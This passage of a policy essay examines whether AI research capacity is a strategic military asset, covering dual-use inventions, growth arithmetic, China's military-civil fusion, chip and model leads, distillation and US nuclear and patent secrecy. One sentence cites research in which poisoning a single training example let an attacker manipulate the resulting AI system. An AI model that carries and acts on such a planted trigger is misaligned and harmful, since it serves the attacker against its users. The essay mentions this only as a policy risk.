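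When a computing centre works on torpedoes, it has less computing time for batteries. But an invention can be shared, so a navy can use a better battery design without taking it away from a carmaker.

ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, was one such invention. Ding and Dafoe describe it as a military investment to keep information flowing after a nuclear attack, though some of the people who ran it said they mainly wanted to let researchers share scarce computers. Either way, the Pentagon didn't plan the enormous civilian industry that followed. American companies gained a great deal from their early start, but the methods were public, so the Chinese army can use them just as easily.

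Early jet airliners had a lot in common with bombers, but by 1988 an American government study was already describing the links between civilian and military aircraft as weaker. Airlines have no use for stealth, for example, and an airliner that is hard to see on radar would be a problem for air traffic controllers.

The research behind stealth aircraft was less separate, because part of it was public. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published a theory of how radio waves scatter from edges. In the 1970s a Lockheed engineer used it to calculate which aircraft shapes would reflect the least radar. Even so, only the United States had stealth aircraft for many years.

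Vaccines are useful to both armies and hospitals, but they rarely favour one country for long. Ding and Dafoe use medical research as an example of work whose benefits easily spread to rivals. A vaccine would become a kind of weapon if one side could withhold it. Situational Awareness describes a scenario in which a country does this with the cure for an engineered disease, which would require both the disease and a deliberate decision to keep the cure secret.

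Secrecy matters even more for codes. A government that found a fast way to factorise large numbers could read other countries' messages, but only until they noticed and changed their codes. This would give it a military advantage with no matching economic one, and if the method became public, it would also threaten the encryption that banks use.

Secrecy can also keep an invention with both military and economic uses from benefiting the economy. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send secret messages without first exchanging a secret key. The agency kept the method secret, so his work did nothing for the economy. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method in 1977 and published it, and it became one of the foundations of secure online payment. Britain didn't reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

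### Turning growth into force

Aschenbrenner combines all three kinds of fusion, and his case for conversion is the easiest to quantify. He thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and that the leading economies would leave the others far behind within a decade.

Suppose two countries start with equal economies, one growing at 20% a year and the other at 3%. After ten years:

ratio of the economies = (1.20 / 1.03)^10 ≈ 4.6

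If the faster country spends 3% of its GDP on defence, the slower one has to spend 4.6 times that share, or about 14%, to match it. This is painful but possible, as the United States spent roughly that much in 1953, during the Korean War. But after 15 years the slower country would need to spend about 30%, and after 20 years 64%, which no country could keep up for long.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. A growth model from RAND suggests that an economy that embraces AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If one country grew at 6.8% and its rival at 3%, the ratio of their GDPs after ten years would be 1.44, and the rival could match the faster-growing country's defence budget by spending 4.3% of its GDP. In their slower scenario, Jones and Tonetti forecast that AI will add only 4% to output by 2040. If only one country got that gain, the other could match its defence budget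 with 3.1% of GDP.

Growth might also accelerate instead of staying at a constant rate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the larger economy grows faster because it can invest more in AI workers, which then produce still more to invest. The essay uses the equation:

output after *t* years = *Y* / (1 − *kYt*)

where *Y* is the starting output and *k* sets the speed. Let *k* be 0.05 and let the two economies start at 1.1 and 1, so that one has a 10% lead. After ten years the lead is 22%. After 18 years the larger economy is 11 times the size of the other. It then becomes infinite within a few months, so nobody should take the last figures literally, but the equation explains how a small lead could become a very large one.

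Forethought's strongest doubt about whether the leader could outgrow everyone else is that rivals would copy its technology. The essay tentatively concludes that the leader probably could, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies under thousands of assumptions. The follower caught up in some cases, but in others even a modest lead kept growing, sometimes only because using AI widely produced data and money for better AI. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, which favours rapid growth.

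Copying or buying a technology doesn't guarantee that a country will use it widely. The Foreign Service Journal reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet years later a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. A slower country with its own AI might do much better, because the AI could explain how to use what the country had copied.

### What the sum leaves out

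The ratio of 4.6 compares two economies in a single year, but armies fight with weapons that governments bought over decades. Suppose that both countries always spend 3% of GDP on defence, that each starts with weapons, built or on order, worth ten times its old annual defence budget, and that weapons don't wear out.

| What we compare after ten years | Faster country's advantage |
|---|---|
| Output that year | 4.6 to 1 |
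| Total defence spending over the ten years | 2.6 to 1 |
| That spending plus the original weapons | 1.9 to 1 |
| The same, if new money takes five years to become weapons | 1.2 to 1 |

An economy more than four times as large might therefore have an arsenal only about a fifth larger. Five years is also optimistic, given how long major American weapons take to arrive. But the faster country could easily afford to spend more than 3%, and old weapons wear out or become obsolete. If AI-automated research produced weapons that made the original arsenals useless, the last two rows would no longer apply. Economic growth alone is slow to produce military strength, so a country that wants a quick military gain from AI needs better weapons as well as more money.

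GDP also includes a lot that is no use in a war. A country could grow at 20% because its people had better medicine and unlimited personalised films. Wages would probably rise too, so each soldier would cost more. The factories might also be in a different country from the AI. Forethought expects American AI companies to sell their services to places that already have workers and machines. If American AI directed a factory in Germany, the resulting robots would be in Germany. The profits could go to California, but a government can't use profits to defend itself at short notice.

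Nuclear weapons break the link between wealth and power more completely. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's small arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous, and further American growth doesn't make its warheads any less destructive. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this deterrent with sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile launched. The interceptors are mainly a matter of money, but the sensors and drones would require inventions that nobody has demonstrated.

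The slower country also has ten years to react. Forethought deliberately sets aside the possibility of other countries using force to stop the leader. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody physically attacked it or imposed a very strong blockade. That is a large condition, because a government that could see the ratio heading for 4.6 might prefer a crisis in year three, while the two sides were still nearly equal.

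Wealth can also give a country power without being converted into military force. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, study the power a country gains from being able to threaten to disrupt trade with a partner. They find that when a country gains more of this power over another, the two engage and negotiate more. When relations worsen, countries adjust their trade to build up such power in advance. A country whose AI discovered the best medicines and batteries could threaten to stop selling them. The threat would depend on the buyer having no good alternative, and it wouldn't help much against an army already advancing.

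### China's military-civil fusion

China's leaders have tried since the 1980s to get civilian and military industries to help each other. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became head of a new commission to oversee it. Arms makers are supposed to pass technology to civilian companies, while private companies and universities supply the armed forces. The policy also covers shared laboratories, common technical standards and transport links that the army can use in a war. In recent years Chinese officials have preferred to speak of integrating national strategic systems and capabilities, but the aims are similar.

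China's policy of joining its civilian and military sectors has not made every Chinese company part of the army, though American politicians sometimes talk as if it has. A Chinese company would certainly find it hard to refuse a direct demand from the state, but the army first has to know that the company has something useful, then buy it, adapt it and train people to use it. Large state-owned defence groups have long dominated Chinese arms production, and private companies have needed special licences and security approvals to compete with them. Xi's use of a commission to join the two sectors is also evidence that they don't yet work as one.

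The policy works best where the same organisation does both military and commercial work. The Jiangnan shipyard in Shanghai built the aircraft carrier *Fujian* and also builds container ships and gas carriers, using the same cranes, steel suppliers and welders. According to Samuels, Japan had a similar advantage because its leading defence contractors were also among its most innovative commercial companies and depended little on military sales. Technology moved easily between the two sides when their engineers worked in the same building.

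China's military buys AI from both state defence organisations and private companies. CSET examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Established state defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many newer private companies and civilian universities had also won contracts. The notices presumably leave out the most secret purchases, and a contract doesn't prove that the military ended up with something useful.

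China's military can also draw on foreign technology. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. China didn't need its policy of military-civil fusion to obtain Llama, because Meta lets people download it.

### What changes when AI does the research

AI-automated R&D mainly strengthens the research capacity that economic and military advantage share. Human researchers usually take a long time to change fields. American physicists moved from universities to radar within months during the Second World War, but they were exceptionally able and already understood radio waves. A battery chemist who had to design propellers would need years of training. An AI model can switch from batteries to propellers with just a different question and different data, and the same copy can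 switch back afterwards.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, come close to treating a country's AI as a single stock of power. They propose to measure national power in AI by a country's total computing power and the number of leading models it has from each generation, without dividing either into military and civilian parts. They compare the models to generations of fighter aircraft, which is useful for judging who is ahead. But a fighter is already a weapon, whereas a computing centre becomes militarily important only when someone gives it military work and has the facilities to use the results. For example, a new propeller still has to be tested in a tank and at sea, neither of which is any use for batteries.

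Using the same computing centres for civilian and military work also creates problems. A rival that photographs a centre from space can't tell whether it is working on batteries or torpedoes, and may assume it is working on weapons. In a war, the rival would have a reason to bomb it. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and weapons research on the same machines could lose the computing for all of them in one attack, so governments may decide to keep some military computing separate even if sharing is cheaper.

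The effect on shared products is much weaker. AI may produce more inventions of every kind, but it doesn't give an airline a reason to want a stealth aircraft. It could make overlooked uses easier to find, because a navy could have an AI system search every new civilian paper for anything useful in a torpedo. That seems likely to work to some degree, though no one has measured how many extra military uses it would uncover. Finding civilian uses for military research would still depend on governments' willingness to publish their findings.

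AI-automated research helps a country turn economic advantage into military advantage only if it raises growth. Even then, the country has to tax the new wealth, decide to spend it on defence and wait for the weapons to be built. Automating research does not remove the political steps. In 1990, Japan had the money and the technology but exported few weapons.

Conclusion A is therefore largely right about computing centres and AI models, but much less right about what they produce. The old tests, based on how something is used and who buys it, still work fairly well at a shipyard or a missile range. They work worst at the start of the process, where a government would have to decide whether a general ability to do research is already a military asset.

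## Whether research capacity is a strategic asset

Officials often call something strategic when they mean only that it matters a great deal. By that standard every part of research capacity would qualify, along with wheat, electricity and primary schools. Ding and Dafoe set a stricter test, which they write as a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is how useful the asset is to a country's economy or armed forces. An *externality* is an effect of a decision on people other than those making it, so the decision-makers tend to neglect it. Economists usually apply the term to companies, but a navy can also neglect something that would mostly help the air force. *Nationalization* is how far the externality favours one country over its rivals. The name is confusing because it has nothing to do with state ownership here, and "rivalry" is clearer.

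Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Infantry platoons depend heavily on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can make or buy all they need, so ordinary military purchasing is enough. A brewing method that improves with practice might give one company a lead that competitors can't close, but beer adds little to national power. Basic science is important and benefits far more people than the university that pays for it, but rival countries can read the same journals.

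The test can give odd results. Nuclear weapons, for example, may score low because governments already give them so much attention. A high score means that an asset needs more attention from the top of government than it would otherwise get, not that it makes a country powerful. For Conclusion B, the need for attention is more useful to know than the power an asset gives, because it bears on whether a government has a reason to step in.

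### How an asset becomes strategic

Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which externalities arise. The *cumulative* logic applies when early success makes later success easier and keeps newcomers out. Their example is aircraft engines. Know-how builds up with each engine, and a newcomer has to spend heavily for years before it can compete, which may be longer than private investors will wait. These advantages can fade as a technology matures. By the 1980s steelmaking had become standardised and spread widely, so the United States gave more ground in trade disputes over steel than over supercomputers.

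Under the *infrastructure* logic, an asset is strategic when it improves many other activities and whoever pays for it collects only some of the gain. Railways let American workers move to new jobs, factories sell to distant customers and farms send fresh food to cities. The railway companies collected the fares but not most of these benefits. Radar could likewise benefit several branches of the armed forces, if they shared it. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but told the air force nothing. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters took off to meet it.

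The *dependency* logic applies when a country needs something that has few suppliers and few substitutes, as Germany needed Chilean nitrates before the First World War. A German company that bought them got a good price and had no reason to consider the harm to Germany if the British navy stopped the ships.

Several logics can apply at once, and they may call for opposite policies. When Churchill considered converting British warships from coal to oil, oil offered the whole navy more speed and range (infrastructure), but Britain, which had plenty of coal, would have to import oil (dependency). Ding and Dafoe think all three logics have applied to both oil and computer chips.

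### A label that officials misapplied

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Japanese success in electronics and manufacturing alarmed American officials, academics and industry groups, who published dozens of lists of critical technologies. The main federal panel gave no criteria for "critical" and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry. Ding and Dafoe use the episode to show the effects of leaving the term undefined.

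Some lists of high-tech industries were too broad. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported that the United States had a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries. Its figures included cash registers and weighing scales because they belonged to the industry "Office and Computing Machines". When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

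The same habit led to a bad policy on machine tools. Also in 1986, the government treated the entire industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries. But many countries made standard machine tools, and the limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were starting to make the United States less dependent on Japan. The United States truly depended on Japan only for a few specialised tools, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

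Meanwhile, the Pentagon neglected some assets that needed attention. In November 1988 a clothing-fibre company called Avtex announced it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets, and the remaining stock would have run out before a replacement could be certified. The government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open. The Pentagon also knew that software was important, but its weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants. The office responsible for introducing a common language never had a budget above $7 million, and the air force sent nobody to a conference on the subject.

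Ding and Dafoe don't claim that better lists would have changed the outcome. Japan's later economic troubles weakened its machine-tool makers regardless of US policy. They also chose a case that suits their theory and judged it with hindsight, so the case is better evidence that officials misuse the label "strategic" than that their test would have worked at the time. Still, AI is at least as broad a category as machine tools, and a government that declared all of it strategic could easily repeat the mistake.

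### Scoring the parts

Some parts of research capacity include very different assets and need to be divided further. Each factor in the table gets a score from 0 to 3, so the highest possible product is 27. The scores are rough judgements, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Part of research capacity | Importance | Externality | Rivalry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
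| Secret model weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Specialised test facilities | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Secret test records | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Skilled people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Unpublished methods | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Ordinary laboratories | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary training data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Published discoveries and open model weights | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

#### Computing power

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares computing power to oil, as a scarce resource concentrated in a few places. IAPS estimates that about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States and 15% is in China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processor chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States therefore depends on foreign companies, even though it owns most of the finished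 computers.

AI companies already recognize the value of computing power. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. But a chip company earns the same from a customer in the United States or China, so it has no financial reason to consider the strategic effect of a sale. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, points out that chips denied to China would find other buyers, mostly American ones. The United States might therefore gain a lot if chip companies refused to sell to China, while the companies would lose little.

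Research capacity scores high on rivalry because a chip can run only one country's work at a time, but a country can use chips it doesn't own. Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers each packed 15 hard drives of data in a suitcase and flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The organisation expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

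China can build its own chips, but advantages in this field accumulate over time, and China is behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles: chipmaking equipment, which American controls make harder to get, and software. Developers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's chips, while the software for Chinese chips is less stable and poorly documented.

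Some people think a shortage of AI chips helps China by forcing its developers to do more with less. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution made this argument after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model had matched GPT-4, which was more than a year older, at about a tenth of the training cost. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy replies that if a shortage were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell theirs. Developers with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train larger models.

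Export controls on chipmaking equipment show how the logics conflict. American companies had about half of the world market when Ding and Dafoe wrote, so the US government could withhold equipment from China. But those companies fund their next machines from sales, so each lost Chinese order could strengthen a competitor in Japan or Europe.

#### Model weights and methods

If a rival steals the weights of a leading model, it gains something very valuable, the company may lose customers, and the company's country loses some of its lead. Because the company bears only part of the damage, it will probably spend too little on guards and network security. Toner (2026) warned in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese companies could also obtain algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware designs through hacking or insiders.

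Rivalry gets only a 2, for two reasons. First, weights are useless without computers to run them. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone may download, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a recommended set-up of 64 or more AI chips. Second, a rival can get much of a model's ability just by using the product, which securing the weights doesn't prevent. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that these answers carry some of the original model's intelligence.

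Research methods spread even faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other laboratories built their own within months. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for another laboratory to reproduce it. Methods also spread from China to the United States, since American companies read Chinese papers. Some methods save more computing power in larger training runs, so even widely known methods can favour the country with more chips.

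Once a discovery is public, its rivalry score falls to about zero. A mathematician in Shanghai can read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as easily as one in San Francisco, though only OpenAI has the model that wrote them. A government could therefore have good reason to guard the system that makes discoveries but not most of the discoveries themselves, with the exception of secret designs such as the navy's propeller.

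#### People, data and laboratories

Skilled people are important because they still choose the problems and judge the results, and a person can't work in two countries at once. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which counts people who published at the NeurIPS conference. Many of them work in the United States, whose companies gain from an education that China paid for. But employers already give these people a great deal of attention. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Employers don't consider the effect on a country when someone leaves it for a job abroad, which is why externality gets a 1 and not a 0. If AI takes over more of the research,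 importance will fall.

Ordinary training data is a weak strategic asset because a rival can make or buy its own. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that China has plenty of experts who could supply training data as good as the West's, and that its developers copy from existing models mainly because this is cheaper. Records of engine failures in tests and recordings of foreign submarines are harder to replace. A navy might also withhold its submarine recordings from an air force that needs them, as the German navy withheld radar from the German air force.

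Data can also give an enemy a way to attack. Ding and Dafoe describe a "poisoned-chalice logic", in which a supplier plants a hidden fault in something a rival will depend on. They cite research in which altering a single training example gave an attacker a way to manipulate the finished AI system. A country that trained its torpedo-design models on a rival's data would take this risk.

Most industrial countries can build an ordinary chemistry laboratory, just as they can build a machine gun. A torpedo range or a jet engine test stand takes years to build, and each weapons programme has an incentive to use it without paying for it. But an expensive facility doesn't necessarily give one country an advantage. ITER, a fusion experiment, would be extremely hard for any one company to duplicate, but Ding and Dafoe give it a zero for rivalry because 35 nations share it and will share most of what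 they learn.

### How long a lead lasts

A high score for rivalry is justified only if one country can stay ahead, which premise 4 also requires. The best evidence on this is about AI models, and by most measures the leaders are only months ahead.

On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. This was a generous standard, and the lag grew to six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score. An earlier Epoch AI study had found a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly.

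The real lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones. American companies also don't always release their best models.

Comparing countries gives a similar result, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed the gap holding steady. In July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of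 four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but it had tested only cyber tasks. The evaluators disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing, but none of them found that America leads by years.

A small lead can still last a long time. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so China has been a few months behind for more than three years. Copying may help explain both why China has stayed close and why it has not taken the lead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. By one account, he thought that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

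#### How much of the gap does copying close?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies. The figures rest largely on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The past relationship between computing power and AI progress suggests that a ratio of 16 should give a lead of about 13 months.

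The calculation depends on ratios, because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last. In its simplest form:

expected lead = 13 months × log(ratio of computing power) / log(16)

If the ratio were 4, the expected lead would be 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observes. Distillation would then help China as much as having four times the chips, as 80,000 Hours describes it. By the same formula, each doubling of the ratio adds only about three months, so even a large advantage in chips gives a modest lead in models.

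The estimate is plausible but weakly supported, because the Institute for Progress had little evidence on how much distillation helps and relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published. In one of these, as Hindustan Times describes it, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a single mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Beren, who works at an AI company that also uses distillation, says the big gains in ability come later in training, when a model learns by trial and error on problems that a computer can check. On that view, ending distillation would hurt China less than ChinaTalk supposes. ChinaTalk thinks the Institute's figure may instead be too low, because followers also gain from leaked ideas and from buying training materials after the price has dropped.

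Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if competitors could no longer copy Claude, argues that China has stayed close only through talent, loopholes in chip controls and distillation. It says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. By late November 2026, distillation and chip rental were both getting harder, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag might grow to nine months. If the lag does grow, it will be the best test yet of how much China relied on following American labs.

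#### What a few months are worth

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. If China is seven months behind but advances at half the American pace from now on, it will need 14 months to match today's American models, and American models will have improved further by then.

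A lead of the same number of months also matters more when research is faster, as in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a seven-month lead would equal 14 months of progress at the old rate. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. This matters more for code-breaking than for torpedoes, which would still need years of testing and production.

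Even if rival countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can run more copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, which by Epoch AI's measure it did not. Its argument that total computing power would matter more than how the best models compare has held up better. If two countries have the same model but one has 16 times the chips, that country can try 16 times as many propeller shapes or work on 16 problems at once. Distillation doesn't close that gap, because it doesn't give the other country more chips. Sixteen times the effort won't produce 16 times the discoveries, though, particularly if each country has only one test tank.

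### When a lead feeds on itself

Most technological leads shrink as others copy. Sytsma, whose simulations at RAND produced both shrinking and growing leads, explains what separates them. His model follows the gap in the quality of two economies' AI and the gap in how widely they use it. Leaving out his terms for hardware and investment, it comes down to two equations. Let *T* be the technology gap and *U* the gap in use:

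yearly change in *T* = *bU* − *aT*

yearly change in *U* = *dT* − *cU*

The rates *a* and *c* measure how fast copying and competition would close each gap if the gaps did not affect each other. The term *b* measures how strongly wider use improves the technology by producing data and experience, and *d* measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. When *a* and *c* are positive, the lead shrinks toward zero if *b* × *d* is smaller than *a* × *c*, and grows if it is larger.

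Suppose both gaps start at 10 points and would each close by 20% a year without feedback. If *b* and *d* are both 0.1, each gap shrinks to about 4 points over ten years. If they are both 0.3, each gap grows to about 27 points. The two countries copy each other at the same rate in both cases. This is why Sytsma says an explosion of self-improving AI is sufficient but not necessary to make a lead permanent.

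Self-improvement affects *a*. If better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research by more than copying helps the follower, *a* becomes negative and the technology gap widens, even if nobody uses the AI for anything else.

A shortage of data centres can help either the follower or the leader. If the leader has too few to use its better AI widely, the follower gains time. But if the leader's profits pay for new data centres faster than the follower can build them, the shortage holds the follower back. Slow investment also gives the follower time, because the leader's better technology takes longer to raise the leader's income.

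The model holds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* constant, but real governments and companies would change them as soon as they saw the gap widening. It also makes two large assumptions, that AI works reliably and that it fully replaces human labour. The second matters less than it seems, because Sytsma shows that a lead can become permanent even if the replacement is only partial. The model covers only income, not how the richer country would turn its advantage into weapons.

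Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China. The lag has stayed within a range of months since 2023, which suggests that copying has roughly kept up with feedback so far. But Epoch AI expects that companies with the most chips will be able to run more AI researchers than their rivals, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same. Chinese developers also say their models are speeding up their research, but nobody has published an assessment of these developers like METR's assessment of Anthropic.

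Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and that acting once the gap is large does little against self-improvement. He advises governments to watch how fast companies are deploying AI and building data centres, and to prepare their responses in advance. But at the start, a lead that will fade looks much like one that will grow, so a government that acts early enough to matter will have to act before it can tell which it faces. It will have about as little evidence as the officials who restricted machine tools in 1986.

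## How states controlled research before AI

American officials had to restrict research in nuclear physics and cryptography before anyone knew what it would produce. A navy can control a discovery by keeping a new propeller design secret, but it controls the ability to make discoveries when it also decides who may study propellers, what they may publish and which foreigners may work in the laboratory. Rules of the second kind affect many more people, most of whom will never discover anything of military use.

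### Nuclear secrets

In April 1940, American physicists agreed to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. No law required this, but they kept to it. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through the foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that the leading names in the field had disappeared. He concluded from this that American research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb. By October the Soviet Union had chosen a scientist to lead the project.

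After the war, the first draft of an American atomic energy law promised free exchange of basic science and allowed restrictions only on technical information. News of Soviet spying broke while Congress was considering the bill, and Congress dropped the distinction. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called Restricted Data, which covered making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power. Under ordinary classification, an official has to decide that a document is sensitive, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided that publishing it was safe. Critics called it "born secret".

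Congress admitted in the Act that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, but it applied the same secrecy rules to power stations as to bombs. By 1953, companies wanted to build reactors. A new Act in 1954 let them see some Restricted Data if they followed the AEC's security rules, though it barely changed the definition of Restricted Data.

The House Committee's history describes the harm done by nuclear secrecy. In 1957 V. Lawrence Parsegian, an engineering professor, told Congress that only a select few knew the current problems of reactor design, so only they could be expected to solve them. American companies also couldn't file foreign patents on secret ideas. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, said outsiders couldn't be sure what was still secret, so they dared publish only what they knew was out of date. In 1956 a panel had recommended that automatic secrecy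 apply only to weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) objected that this would let the military decide which reactor research to keep secret, a power that Congress had given to a civilian agency.

The Atomic Energy Act was least clear about people who had never worked for the government. In 1960 several companies began to explore gas centrifuges, which could make bomb material in small plants that are easy to hide. By 1964 staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were arguing that the law covered any information within its definition of restricted data, whoever had thought of it. Under that reading, a chemist with a new idea for enriching uranium would have needed permission to tell a colleague. Justice Department lawyers doubted that Congress had meant this. The AEC redrafted its rule for years and never issued it. When a Michigan company came forward in 1969 with its own research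 on laser fusion, which could help in designing hydrogen bombs, the AEC went back to an older method, signing contracts that paid companies nothing but gave it a legal basis for controlling what they released.

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against the press. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and written an article about it for the magazine *The Progressive*. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a small Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from a computer programmer that contained much the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on lawyers.

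Despite the secrecy rule, the United States lost its monopoly on the bomb in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one it had built with help from its spies. Britain, France and China followed. The House Committee saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a tacit admission that the know-how was already public, because the treaty set up inspections of nuclear material and did not try to control information. Someone who had read Morland's article would still have needed plutonium to build a bomb. The Energy Department disagreed with the committee, telling it in 1980 that automatic secrecy was as vital as ever because more countries and terrorists might want a bomb.

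### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates the order can go to prison for up to two years.

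The Act has a gap because it covers only people who apply for a patent. An independent inventor who designed a better torpedo battery could describe it in a magazine instead, giving up only the chance to patent it.

Secrecy orders on patent applications affect very little research. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 132 new orders in the year to September 2017, only 39 of them on private inventions in which the government had no property interest. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 50 a year, out of 600,000 applications. The rate is therefore between one in 4,500 and one in 12,000. Most orders stay in force for years, so the total in effect is much larger than the number issued each year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was 5,792 in September 2018, not far below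 the 6,149 that the House Committee reports for 1958. The government has not published its current criteria, so outsiders can't judge whether it chooses the right inventions.

An order can be costly for the inventor who receives it. The Act provides for compensation, but the House Committee found only 29 claims since 1945, fewer than one for every thousand orders. Agencies had little reason to settle, and the claimants who did well tended to be companies that could wait. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for a radar invention that had been under an order during the Second World War.

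One secrecy order covered radar-absorbing tiles that a company called Conductron made for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles themselves were also classified, so Conductron couldn't throw away the scrap, and by June 1970 it had 27,000 pounds. Burning the scrap would have cost the Air Force about $650,000 and made the furnace classified too, because molten residue would have stuck to its walls. Conductron saw commercial uses for the tiles in antenna design but couldn't tell most engineers that they existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970 but left the order on the patent application in force until 1975.

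### The fight over codes

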